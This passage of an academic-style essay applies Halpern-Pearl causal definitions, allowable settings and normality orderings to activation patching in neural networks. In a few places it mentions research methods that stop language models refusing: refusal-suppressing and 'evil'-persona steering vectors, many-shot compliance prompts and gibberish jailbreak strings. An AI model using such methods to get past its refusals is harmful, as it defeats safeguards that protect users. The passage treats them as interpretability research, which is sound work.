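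The third example, from Sarah McGrath, concerns omissions. Billy promises to water Suzy's plant while she is away, but he doesn't, and it dies. It would also have lived if Vladimir Putin had watered it. If the model has a variable for Putin's watering, his failure to water the plant passes the but-for test just as Billy's does. If the model disallows the settings in which Putin waters it, his omission cannot satisfy AC2(a). Halpern and Pearl add that most modelers would leave this variable out. But if Suzy's sister Maggie has a key and visits the house, they think it reasonable to allow settings in which she waters the plant.

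The example of Putin's omission shows that the set of allowable settings, E, can rule out even a but-for cause, such as a successful plain patch of one variable. No other part of the 2005 definition could rule out such a patch.

### The railway switch

The last of the four examples is about representation. An engineer flips a switch (F = 1), sending an approaching train down the left-hand track instead of the right-hand one. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives (A = 1). If a single variable T represents which track the train takes, flipping the switch is a cause of the train taking the left-hand track but not of its arrival, because the train arrives either way.

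Now replace T with two variables, LT for the left track and RT for the right:

LT = F,  RT = 1 − F,  A = LT ∨ RT.

In the actual situation F = 1, LT = 1 and RT = 0. Hold RT at 0 and set F to 0. The switch now points to the right-hand track, but the train does not go down it, so LT = RT = 0 and the train does not arrive. Flipping the switch has become a cause of the arrival. In the 2001 version, Halpern and Pearl note that RT = 0 conflicts with F = 0 "under normal situations". (The 2005 version mixes up left and right in places.)

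Halpern and Pearl discuss two possible exclusions. A train cannot take both tracks, so it seems reasonable to disallow LT = RT = 1, but flipping the switch would still be a cause of the arrival. The modeler could also disallow every setting in which the train does not take the track the switch selects. Flipping the switch would then not be a cause of the arrival, just as it is not in the one-track model.

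Halpern and Pearl do not think the modeler has to do this. They ask whether a change in representation can turn a non-cause into a cause, and answer, "It can and it should!" In the two-variable model, the tracks are separate mechanisms, so one can fail while the other works. A modeler who chooses this model has allowed for a malfunctioning track, and if the right-hand track might fail, flipping the switch could determine whether the train arrives.

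### Three reasons to exclude a setting

Halpern and Pearl call several of these settings unreasonable, but for different reasons. One useful distinction is whether any context could produce the setting without changing any of the equations.

| Setting | Could a context produce it? | Verdict that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Larry is waiting outside | Yes | The accident caused the finger to work |
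| Putin waters the plant | Yes | Putin's omission caused the plant's death |
| A rock hits the bottle but does not shatter it | No | The noise caused the shattering |
| The switch points right but the train does not go right | No | Flipping the switch caused the arrival |
| The train is on both tracks | No | None |

The settings involving Larry and Putin are only farfetched, because both men could behave differently while every mechanism in the model worked as usual. The settings with the unbroken bottle and the empty track require something to interfere with a mechanism, such as a blockage on the line. The setting with the train on both tracks is impossible in a stronger sense, because a train can't be in two places at once.

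In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) propose avoiding impossible combinations through the choice of variables. They say that variables should not have logically related values. For example, if one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another records whether she says it loudly, it makes no sense to set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". They object to LT and RT on similar grounds and replace them with LB and RB, which record whether each track is blocked and can take any combination of values. A failure of the right-hand track is now RB = 1, which a different context could produce, so what looks like a broken mechanism in one model may be only an unusual circumstance in another.

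Sometimes a modeler needs logically related variables. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of LDL, HDL and total cholesterol. If the total is simplified to the sum of LDL and HDL, nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because 120 and 70 add up to 190. The paper adds a set C of permitted combinations to the model. Unlike E, C can also restrict the context, and it changes what an intervention does. Suppose a model records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the context fixes it at 35 °C. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 has no solution, because the equation for Celsius still gives 35. The modeler first has to disconnect the Celsius variable from its equation, and the constraint then makes it 40. With E, the equations still give an outcome for a disallowed setting, but the tester is not allowed to use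 it.

A modeler might try to avoid these judgments by allowing exactly the settings that some context can produce. This would remove the noise and the switch from the list of causes, but not the accident or Putin's omission. It would also wrongly make Billy's throw a cause of the bottle shattering in the original example. His throw fails AC2(b) because of a setting in which he throws, Suzy does not, and his rock still fails to hit. No context produces that setting, since his aim is perfect, so the modeler would disallow it and his throw would pass AC2(b). Halpern's 2008 definition avoids this problem because it restricts only AC2(a).

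### What an unreachable activation state resembles

In the network with three hidden units, a patch produced the state (2, 1, 1), which no input can produce. The state is still logically possible, because the experimenter stores the three numbers in memory and the network calculates an output from them. A logical conflict could arise if the model had variables for h₁, h₂ and the projection of the state along (1, 1, 0)/√2, since h₁ and h₂ determine the projection. Beckers and colleagues mention a similar conflict in a model with both Cartesian and polar coordinates. The modeler can avoid the conflict by using only one description of the activations.

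The state (2, 1, 1) also isn't farfetched in the way that Larry is, because no input, however strange, produces it. The nearest equivalent to Larry would be a strange prompt that changes the value along a direction that is dormant on ordinary prompts. Such a prompt may be very unlikely, but the network would process it in the usual way.

The patch most closely resembles a broken mechanism. The equation for h₂ gives 0 on every input, but the patch sets it to 1, just as the tester keeps the right-hand track empty when the switch points to it. Halpern and Pearl's treatment of the switch therefore gives some reason to allow unreachable states. A modeler who gives each activation its own variable and equation treats the activations as separate mechanisms, like the two tracks.

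Halpern made this commitment explicit in 2014, writing that adding a variable "commits us to be able to intervene on it". In one of his examples, a switch connects a bulb to one of two power sources, and an extra variable records whether the first source is powering the bulb. Setting this variable to 0 when the source is on and the switch points to it could represent a faulty connection. Activations meet Halpern's requirement because researchers can easily intervene on them.

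But the comparison with a faulty connection is weaker for a network in ordinary use. Tracks get blocked and wires come loose, so it is useful to know what would happen then. A network normally performs the same calculations on every run, and h₂ departs from its equation only when someone changes it. If we allow a malfunctioning track because tracks sometimes malfunction, that reason does not apply to (2, 1, 1) unless someone intends to alter the network.

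### Defending the choice of settings

Halpern and Pearl don't think E gives the modeler too much freedom, because "it is up to a modeler to defend her choice of model". A modeler could defend excluding Putin by arguing that the idea of him watering the plant is too ridiculous to consider. They accept that the choice of allowable settings is subjective and depends partly on what the model is for.

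The worry is serious because a modeler could ensure that φ has no causes by disallowing every setting in which φ is false. Halpern and Hitchcock raise much the same problem for the later normality orderings. They compare the modeler to a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident. The lawyer must be able to justify the model, and the other side must know what would count as a fair objection to it.

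Part of Halpern and Pearl's answer does not carry over to neural networks. They discuss a story in which a sergeant and a major both shout "Charge!" and a corporal charges. In one model both orders are causes, and in another only the major's is. They argue that the models differ because the story is ambiguous about how the corporal decides whom to obey. A network's weights leave no such ambiguity. Two researchers could agree on every variable and equation and still choose different sets E, and learning more about the equations would not settle their disagreement.

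A defense has to appeal to something else. Halpern and Hitchcock list several kinds of norm that affect what people consider normal, and two could apply to a network. One is statistical, and a state is abnormal in this sense if it never or hardly ever occurs on a stated set of inputs. Researchers can test this by running the network, although a finite sample cannot prove that no input produces a given state. The other is proper functioning, the sense in which hearts and spark plugs are supposed to work in certain ways. One could argue that ordinary training adjusts the weights only in response to states that training inputs produce, so the network's response to other states is a side effect. This argument is weaker because usually nobody has specified what a particular neuron should do, as engineers have for spark plugs.

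The best defense for a choice of E is probably the purpose of the causal model. Someone who wants to explain why a language model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome" has good reason to exclude states that no prompt produces, but those states matter to someone who plans to change the model's behaviour by editing its activations and needs to know how it will respond. The two can reasonably choose different sets E for the same network if each says which question the set is meant to answer.

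They should also choose E before they see the result of the patch. A researcher who excludes a patched state only because it implicates the wrong component has assumed the answer that the experiment was supposed to provide. The Putin case has a similar problem, because it is hard to separate the judgment that his watering the plant is too ridiculous to consider from the judgment that he did not cause its death.

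## Which patched states the allowable settings exclude

To keep unreachable states out of patching experiments, a modeler could let E contain exactly the settings that some input produces. In the network with three hidden units, the input x gives h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x and y = x, so E is the set of all settings (h₁, h₂, h₃, y) of the form (x, 0, x, x).

Two patches from the input 3 into the input 1 test this choice well. Patching h₃ gives the hidden state (1, 0, 3), and patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2, 1, 1). Both patches change the output from 1 to 3. E would be useful if it allowed the patch of h₃, the unit that seems to carry the input, and excluded the second patch, which works through the dormant unit h₂.

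No published paper seems to have applied allowable settings to activation patching, so the verdicts below are derived from the definitions and are not established results. Strobel and colleagues use the 2015 definition, which restricts contingencies to actual values and has no set E. Research on causal abstraction, the study of whether a simpler algorithm describes what a network does, comes closer. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains, Beckers and Halpern give each model in that theory a set of allowed interventions. Such a set limits what an experimenter may change, for example by permitting changes to h₁ but not to h₂, whereas E limits which combinations of values may occur.

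Which patched states E excludes then depends on which values have to belong to E. These could be only the values the experimenter imposes, or also the values that follow from them.

### Checking only the imposed values

Halpern and Pearl's rule for partial settings requires only that some setting in E agree with the imposed values. A plain patch imposes values copied from a source run, and that run is a setting in E. On this reading, E excludes no plain patch from a single source, in any network. For example, setting h₃ to 3 is allowable because the input 3 gives h₃ = 3.

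E also allows the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 if the model has a variable for that direction, V = (h₁ + h₂)/√2. The patch sets V to 3/√2, its value on the input 3. If the model has only h₁, h₂ and h₃, the same patch sets h₁ to 2 and h₂ to 1, and E excludes it because no setting in E has h₂ = 1.

Adding the unpatched units to the contingency also changes whether E allows the patch. While patching h₃ to 3, the tester can hold h₁ at 1 and h₂ at 0. This makes no difference to the network, because neither unit depends on h₃ and both would have kept those values anyway. But the imposed values now include both h₁ = 1 and h₃ = 3, which no input produces together, so E excludes the patch.

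AC2 requires only that some division of the variables into Z and W works, so the tester can leave h₁ and h₂ in Z, where the equations set them. Halpern and Pearl point out that, under the preliminary definition, a variable that keeps its value throughout the test can move from Z to W without affecting AC2. Such a move can affect AC2 once the imposed values have to be reachable together.

The results are the opposite of what someone worried about dormant pathways would want. Path patching and the witnesses in *Slaying the Hydra* both mix source-run and base-run values that usually no single input produces together. E would therefore exclude most of the tests that freeze components to isolate a route, but would allow a plain patch that activates a dormant unit.

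### Checking the whole resulting state

A stricter rule applies E to the complete setting after the network has recomputed everything downstream of the patch. The example in which a noise delays Suzy's throw also required this rule, because the tester never imposed the rock's direct hit.

For a network, the stricter rule excludes almost every patched state. In Asiaee's small network, every unpatched run satisfies H₂ = f₂(H₁), so every setting in E does too. If an experimenter replaces H₂ with its source value and leaves H₁ alone, the equation fails unless the source and base values are equal, in which case the patch changes nothing. The same is true of any variable whose equation takes only endogenous variables as inputs. In a language model, that covers everything after the first step, which turns the words of the prompt into vectors.

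The only tests left set all the variables to the values they have on the same input. In the three-unit network, replacing the whole hidden state with (3, 0, 3) is such a test, because the hidden units depend directly on x. But the experimenter could have learned the same thing by running the network on x = 3.

### A unit with no effect becomes a cause

Restricting the tests to reachable settings also weakens AC2(b). For example, h₁ = 1 should not count as a cause of y = 1, since h₁ has no effect on the output.

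A tester can set h₁ to 3 and, as the contingency, also set h₃ to 3. The output becomes 3, so AC2(a) holds. Under the preliminary definition, h₁ = 1 then fails AC2(b), because returning h₁ to 1 while h₃ stays at 3 leaves the output at 3. But no input gives h₁ = 1 and h₃ = 3, so AC2(b) no longer covers that combination once E is applied. Every combination it still covers gives y = 1, so h₁ = 1 counts as a cause of the output. The result is the same whether E applies to the imposed values or to the whole resulting setting. Billy's throw became a cause of the shattering in the same way when the modeler allowed only settings that some context could produce.

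Halpern's 2008 definition restricts only AC2(a), and that remedy works here. The unit h₁ again fails AC2(b), but h₃ still passes, even if AC2(a) requires the whole resulting setting to be in E. The tester sets h₃ to 3 with h₁ = 3 as the contingency, which reproduces the run on the input 3. Setting h₃ back to 1 then returns the output to 1, as AC2(b) requires.

That last check puts the network in the state (3, 0, 1), which no input produces. So a modeler who bans unreachable states from AC2(a) still needs them in AC2(b) to distinguish between the unit that carries the input and a unit that merely varies with the input.

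### Checking from the patched layer onward

A patch in the middle of a network always conflicts with the layers before it, but the later layers take no direct input from the earlier ones. This also holds for transformers with skip connections if a "layer" includes everything that passes through at that depth. A modeler could therefore require only that the patched layer and all later layers match what some input produces.

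This rule guarantees that a patch cannot activate a pathway that is inactive on every input, because when the patched layer is in the state that an input x* produces, the rest of the network does exactly what it does on x*. The rule also allows an experimenter to replace the whole state of a layer, which the stricter rule did not.

The guarantee also makes the rule nearly useless for locating which parts of a network matter. Every patch that passes gives the same output as some unpatched input. A patch of a whole layer must give the source run's output, so it cannot show which part of the layer mattered. In the three-unit network, the rule excludes (2, 1, 1) because h₂ is 1 and (1, 0, 3) because h₁ and h₃ differ. It therefore does not distinguish the patch of h₃ from the patch through the dormant unit.

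### Leaving out what has no effect

E excludes the state (1, 0, 3) only because h₁ still has its base value, and h₁ has no effect on anything. Suppose the modeler drops h₁ and asks only whether some input produces the pair (h₂, h₃). Inputs produce pairs of the form (0, x). Patching h₃ gives (0, 3), which the input 3 also gives. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (1, 1), which no input gives. E now allows the first patch and excludes the second, as most people would want.

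However, the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, so every direction perpendicular to (0, 2, 1) is disconnected, not just the h₁ axis. These directions fill a plane. If the modeler drops the whole plane, only the value of y remains of the hidden state. Every value of y is reachable, so E excludes nothing. The good result came from dropping only one line in the plane, the h₁ axis.

Another line in the same plane gives the opposite result. Makelov and colleagues describe the hidden layer in rotated coordinates, which, apart from one change of sign, are

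V = (h₁ + h₂)/√2,
P = (h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃)/√6,
Q = (−h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/√3.

In these coordinates, the output is y = √2 V + √3 Q. On an input x, V is x/√2, P is 3x/√6 and Q is 0. So V now carries the input to the output, as h₃ did before. P, like h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and Q, like h₂, is dormant. A modeler who starts from this description will drop P and ask whether some input produces a given pair of values (V, Q).

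| Patched part | Hidden state | (h₂, h₃) | Reachable? | (V, Q) | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (3, 0, 3) | (0, 3) | Yes | (3/√2, 0) | Yes |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes | (3/√2, −2/√3) | No |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 3) | Yes | (1/√2, 2/√3) | No |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | No | (3/√2, 0) | Yes |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (2, −1, 1) | (−1, 1) | No | (1/√2, −2/√3) | No |

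The rotated description reverses the verdicts on the two test patches. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is now the ordinary patch, and patching h₃ activates the dormant coordinate Q. Restricting only AC2(a) does not help, because V then passes the definition just as h₃ did, with P in the role of h₁. The network, its inputs and the rule for membership in E are the same in both descriptions, which differ only in the modeler's choice of variables.

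### Whether the choice of variables is arbitrary

Makelov and colleagues concede the point for the three-unit network, but reply that a real model has distinct components. In their language-model examples, the suspect direction is in an MLP layer, while the feature is in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. A rotation that made the suspect direction look ordinary would have to define variables that mix MLP activations with the residual stream.

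They think such variables would give worse explanations, because the parts of a transformer seem to do different jobs. Tasks that manipulate text in the prompt, such as the name task, rely mostly on attention heads, while research has linked MLP layers to recalling facts and common word pairs. They also accept that calling the MLP direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous" if one may freely redraw the boundaries between components.

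The choice of variables matters even if nobody proposes a strange rotation. An MLP layer has many outputs, so a modeler can drop all its disconnected directions at once, without choosing a basis, by asking whether some input produces the layer's output, W_out act. The suspect patch adds a multiple of W_out v_dorm to this output. If natural inputs hardly ever move the output that way, a large enough multiple gives an output that no input produces. But the layer then adds its output to the residual stream and, on Makelov and colleagues' account, the dormant direction makes the layer write along the same direction that other components already use for the feature. After the addition, the sum may be close to what it would be if the feature had really changed. The modeler can exclude the patch only by keeping the MLP's output as a separate variable.

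That choice seems reasonable to mechanistic interpretability researchers who already explain models component by component, but the case for it comes from what is known about transformers, not from the definition of E. It also doesn't help when the ordinary pathway and the suspect one lie inside the same component, because a rotation there crosses no component boundary.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also shows how much depends on the choice of variables. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be made to match any algorithm for the same task by some invertible change of variables within each layer, if non-linear changes are allowed. Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with random weights. These models cannot do the name task, yet their responses to patches matched the algorithm's predictions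 100% of the time. Sutter and colleagues note that allowing only linear changes of variables removes this problem. But a rotation is linear, so that restriction would not prevent the reversal in the three-unit network.

A modeler might hope to avoid choosing by putting both sets of variables in one model. The constraints that Beckers and colleagues add to causal models make this possible, since they can require V to equal (h₁ + h₂)/√2. But then setting V alone is what they call an ambiguous intervention, like changing someone's total cholesterol without saying which kind. Starting from (1, 0, 1), there are several ways to raise V to 3/√2:

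- Raising h₁ alone gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.
- Holding P and Q fixed, as a subspace patch does, gives (2, 1, 1) and the output 3.
- Raising h₂ alone gives (1, 2, 1) and the output 5.

To say which of these is meant, the experimenter has to say what stays fixed, and that is the same choice of variables again.

### Which inputs count

The three-unit network accepts any number as its input, so its reachable states form a continuous line. A language model accepts strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the modeler has to decide which strings count as allowable inputs.

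The narrowest option is to build E only from prompts for the task under study. For the name task, Makelov and colleagues fill three sentence templates from lists of 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, which allows about two billion prompts. This E would still exclude many states that other ordinary text produces. A direction that is dormant on sentences about Mary and John may be in constant use in recipes or computer code, so a patch that moves it does not necessarily do anything unusual for the model.

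Natural text is closer to what people mean by a model's ordinary operation, but it has no clear boundary. It includes misspellings, lists of numbers and half-finished sentences, and any corpus is only a sample of it. The modeler would need a cutoff for how improbable a string may be.

Allowing every token string up to the model's maximum length removes the need for that judgment, but it also lets in gibberish and prompts designed to make the model misbehave. Some of these strings might activate a pathway that is dormant on all normal text, and E would then allow patches that do the same. This is sensible for studying what users could make a model do, but worse for explaining why the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome", because it counts a pathway as available even if only gibberish activates it.

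Even this most generous option gives a finite set. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which makes about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens, but each string produces only one state at a given place in the network. These states are isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. An average of several states is unlikely to land exactly on one of the points, as is a state with random noise added or one shifted by a steering vector (a fixed vector that experimenters add to activations to change a model's behaviour). If E contains only exactly reachable states, it excludes nearly all such averaged, noised and steered states. It also excludes nearly every subspace patch, however faithful, because the patched state combines a new value along one direction with old values along all the others.

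The result would be different if inputs could vary continuously. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) finds that many building blocks of modern networks can, for almost all settings of their weights, produce any output given a suitable input vector. A chain of such blocks can too. Experimenters sometimes feed a language model arbitrary vectors in place of tokens. If these vectors counted as inputs, and every block before the patched site could produce any output, E would exclude no states there.

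The inside of an MLP layer, where Makelov and colleagues found their suspect directions, is an exception. In GPT-2 small, the layer computes 3,072 activations at each position from a vector of 768 numbers. Even if that vector could take any value, the activations would lie on a surface of at most 768 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. A patch along an arbitrary direction will usually move the activations off that surface. So an E with continuous inputs could still exclude states inside the layer, but it would not be especially likely to exclude the misleading ones.

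### Whether a prompt can produce a patched state

Two recent papers replace part of this counting argument with proofs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, any two different prompts give a transformer different internal states at the last token. The proof assumes that the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the network's components are smooth in a suitable sense, and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

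The proof treats the squared distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different states, for instance by making an attention head copy the first token on which the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. Training does not change this, because a gradient step cannot move a continuous distribution of weights onto a set with no volume.

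Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly and found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, well above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Their algorithm, SipIt, tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the resulting state matches. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the states of GPT-2 small. Collisions are still possible if someone gives two tokens identical vectors by hand. The proof does not cover quantized models, which store their weights at low precision, but the researchers found no collisions when they tested those either.

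For patching, this means that a reachable last-token state determines its whole prompt. Suppose an experimenter copies the entire last-token state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in". If injectivity holds at the patched layer, as the comparisons across layers suggest, only the Eiffel Tower prompt produces that state. The earlier positions still hold the states of the Colosseum prompt, so no prompt produces the combination. E would exclude this patch even under the lenient rule that checks only the patched layer and what follows, although the patch copies a complete, natural state and is among the most standard experiments in the field.

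Injectivity concerns only the states that prompts produce, so by itself it does not show that a given state is out of reach. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, extend the argument to steering vectors. They prove that, with probability 1, a random steering vector takes a model to a state that no prompt produces. The same is true of the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between two average states, if each average covers at least two prompts. With only one prompt on each side, the vector would be the difference between two natural states, and adding it to one would give the other, which is a whole-state patch. They also show that if a vector is chosen to force a match with another prompt at one position, the states almost surely differ again at the next.

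Mishra and colleagues tested two steering vectors on three small models with up to about a billion parameters, using ten prompts for each vector. One vector suppressed refusals and the other gave the model an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered every prompt from the natural states, but from the steered states it failed at the first token every time. SipIt assumes that the prompt has the same length as the original, so they also tried longer prompts that began with up to 64 examples of the model complying with requests it would normally refuse. With enough examples the model stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its internal states moved further from the steered ones, so a prompt can evidently produce similar behaviour through different internal states.

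These theorems settle whether exact matches exist, but that is the less useful question, because almost any change to a state, however small, makes it exactly unreachable. Noise in the ninth decimal place is enough, though nobody expects such noise to activate a dormant pathway. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still recovers the right prompt if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens would give. A state with so little noise is unreachable but still identifies its prompt. If E allowed only exactly reachable states, it would exclude this state along with (2, 1, 1).

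Allowing states within some distance of a reachable one may not be enough, because, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* points out, a state that diverges from the natural ones can be harmless or harmful depending on the network. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, but they found that steering can change the model's behavior even when the steered states remain closest to those of the original prompt. When they replaced each steered state with the token whose natural state was nearest, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it in its normal, unsteered way.

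## Why Halpern replaced the fixed set of allowable settings

Halpern dropped the fixed set E in 2008, three years after publishing it, because some everyday stories suggested that no single list of reasonable situations gives the right verdicts in every context. Halpern and co-authors have since proposed several replacements, which treat patched activation states differently.

### A bodyguard and a hundred doctors

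In the first story, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people would not say that the antidote caused the survival. Let A = 1 if the assassin holds back, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS = 1 if the victim survives. Then VS = max(A, B), the same equation as for a forest that either of two matches can burn down. As Halpern points out, a definition based only on the equations therefore has to treat the antidote like a match, and under the preliminary definition both the antidote and the assassin's holding back are causes of the survival.

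The set E can handle this story, because the modeler can disallow every setting in which the assassin poisons the coffee. The second story is harder for E. Billy is in hospital with a mild illness, and any of the hospital's 100 doctors could treat him on Monday. Doctor 1 is responsible for Billy but forgets, and Billy is still sick on Tuesday. We want to blame doctor 1 and not the other 99, although treatment by any of them would have cured him.

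Suppose doctor 1 is responsible for Billy and forgets to treat him. In another context, doctor 2 is responsible and forgets. For doctor 2's omission to count as a cause in that context, the fixed set E of allowable settings must contain one in which doctor 2 is responsible and treats Billy. But E is the same in every context, so this setting is also allowed when doctor 1 is the one who forgot. It makes doctor 2 responsible instead of doctor 1, and Billy's sickness then depends on whether doctor 2 treats him. Doctor 2's omission therefore becomes a cause, and the same argument works for the other 98 doctors. Halpern concludes that which settings count as reasonable has to depend on the context.

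### Ranks instead of a fixed set

Halpern's replacement is a ranking function, κ. It gives each world (an assignment of a value to every variable) a rank of 0, 1, 2 and so on, or ∞, and a higher rank means a less normal world. Let s_u be the actual world in context u. A test under AC2(a), which sets X to x′ and W to w′, is now legitimate only if some world s contains those values and

κ(s) ≤ κ(s_u).

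AC2(b) has no such restriction. The rule reflects an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change its exceptional features and keep the routine ones. In effect, each context has its own set of allowable settings, and the set is larger when the actual situation is more unusual.

Halpern first considered requiring a strictly lower rank. But if a candidate wins an election 6 to 5 and all voting patterns are equally normal, a strict rule would mean that no voter caused the victory. A strict rule would also forbid patching from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, or the reverse, because the two are about equally ordinary.

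For the doctors, Halpern uses these ranks:

| Rank | World | Number of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody is responsible for Billy and nobody treats him | 1 |
| 1 | One doctor is responsible and treats him | 100 |
| 2 | One doctor is responsible and nobody treats him | 100 |
| 3 | One doctor is responsible and a different doctor treats him | 9,900 |

When doctor 1 forgets, the actual world has rank 2. The tester may therefore use the world in which doctor 1 treats Billy, which has rank 1, but not the world in which doctor 1 is responsible and doctor 2 treats Billy, which has rank 3. If doctor 1 does treat Billy, the actual world has rank 1. Halpern wants the treatment to be a cause of Billy's recovery, but the obvious alternative, in which doctor 1 is responsible and nobody treats Billy, has rank 2 and is too abnormal. He therefore uses the world of rank 0, in which nobody treats Billy and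 doctor 1 is not responsible for him.

As written, though, the rule does not give the intended verdict on the other doctors. It requires only that some sufficiently normal world contain the imposed values. To test doctor 2's omission, the tester imposes only T₂ = 1, which also holds in the rank 1 world where doctor 2 is responsible and treats Billy. The rule therefore allows the test, and doctor 2's omission counts as a cause.

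The bodyguard example has a similar problem. Halpern gives rank 0 to coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to coffee with one of them and rank 2 to coffee with both. The actual coffee contains only the antidote, and the test needs coffee that contains only the poison. Both worlds have rank 1, so the rule allows the test and makes the antidote a cause. Halpern, and Halpern and Hitchcock in their 2011 paper, say that the rule forbids the test and the antidote is not a cause because the poisoned coffee is less normal than the actual coffee, but the ranks they give do not support this.

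### What ranks allow in a network

The argument about the doctors depends on a setting that is reasonable in one context and unreasonable in another. But once the modeler has fixed a set of inputs, the same states are reachable whichever input is the base. In the three-unit network, no input produces (2, 1, 1), so that state is unreachable whether the experimenter starts from an input of 1 or 100. The argument is therefore no reason to give up a fixed list of reachable states.

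A modeler who prefers ranks can still exclude unreachable states by giving them rank ∞. Every unpatched run has a finite rank, so no base input, however strange, could make an unreachable state acceptable. But the 2008 rule checks only the imposed values, so it excludes no plain patch from an equally ordinary source, which is also the main weakness of the lenient reading of E.

The doctors example matters more for choosing among reachable states. The state a recipe produces is normal when a model processes recipes, but it may not be a reasonable alternative to the state the Colosseum prompt produces. A fixed E that contains both states lets a tester use either one in any context. Ranks do not solve this problem, because they measure how unusual a world is, not how much it differs from the actual one. Recipes and sentences about landmarks are equally ordinary, so they would have the same rank.

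Ranks do matter when the base input is unusual. Suppose that ordinary prompts have rank 0, and that a prompt containing a string of gibberish, which stops a model from refusing harmful requests, has rank 2. A researcher may then copy any activation from an ordinary run into the gibberish run, which is a natural way to find the component responsible for the failure to refuse. But the rule allows a patch from the gibberish run into an ordinary run only if some ordinary prompt also produces the copied value. This asymmetry suits a researcher who wants to explain a failure by comparing it with normal operation.

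However, when the base input is unusual, the rule also allows states unrelated to what makes it unusual. With the gibberish prompt as the base, the rule allows patches from every other prompt of rank 2 or below, including one that activates a completely different pathway. The modeler might also give rank 1 to unreachable states that are close to natural ones. The rule would then forbid slightly noisy activations in an ordinary run but allow them in the gibberish run, even though noise is no more informative there.

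### A partial ordering of worlds

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2015) replace the ranks with an ordering in which s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. Two worlds can be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other. In the bodyguard example, the actual world contains an unusual antidote and the alternative contains an unusual poison, so the two are incomparable and the tester may not use the alternative, as intended. For the same reason, a strange prompt need not make unrelated strange states acceptable.

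The new rule also changes what the ordering compares. The 2008 rule required only that some world containing the imposed values be at least as normal as s_u. The new rule requires this of the complete world that results from imposing those values in context u. If the tester imposes only T₂ = 1, doctor 1 is still responsible for Billy and the resulting world has rank 3, so that test is no longer legitimate.

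Doctor 2's omission is still a cause under Halpern's ranks, however. The contingency can set A₁ = 0 and A₂ = 1, which makes doctor 2 responsible, and the test then sets T₂ = 1. The complete world now has rank 1. AC2(b) also holds, because Billy stays sick when T₂ goes back to 0. The modeler cannot simply forbid changes in who is responsible, because Halpern relied on such a change to make doctor 1's treatment a cause of Billy's recovery.

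If "normal" means "reachable", the new rule excludes almost every patch to a network, as the strict reading of E did. But Halpern and Hitchcock let the normality ordering include worlds that break the model's equations, and they suggest building it from the typical values of individual variables. One world is then more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value and none has a less typical one.

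This suggestion works well in the three-unit network. If all inputs are equally typical, every value of h₁ or h₃ is typical, but the only typical value of h₂ is 0. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 3), where each unit has a typical value, so the rule allows it. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2, 1, 1), where h₂ has an atypical value, so the rule excludes it. The unit h₁, which has no effect on the output, still fails AC2(b). No reading of E gave all these results unless the modeler first left out h₁.

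The method works here because it ignores that h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input. In other networks, ignoring such relations allows the wrong patches. For example, in the network with output y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, h₁ and h₂ cancel on every natural input. Patching h₂ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and reverses the network's decision because h₁ and h₂ no longer cancel. The rule allows this patch because each of the four values is typical by itself.

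The choice of variables matters as much as before. In the rotated description of the three-unit network, the dormant coordinate is Q and its only typical value is 0. Patching h₃ changes Q, so the rule now excludes that patch and allows the one along (1, 1, 0)/√2.

Deeper networks raise another difficulty because a patch to a later layer breaks an equation between endogenous variables. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that these variables typically follow their equations unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, so the patched world is less normal than the unpatched run. The modeler would have to give a reason for treating the violation as typical, and that reason would determine whether the patch is allowed.

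### Degrees of causation

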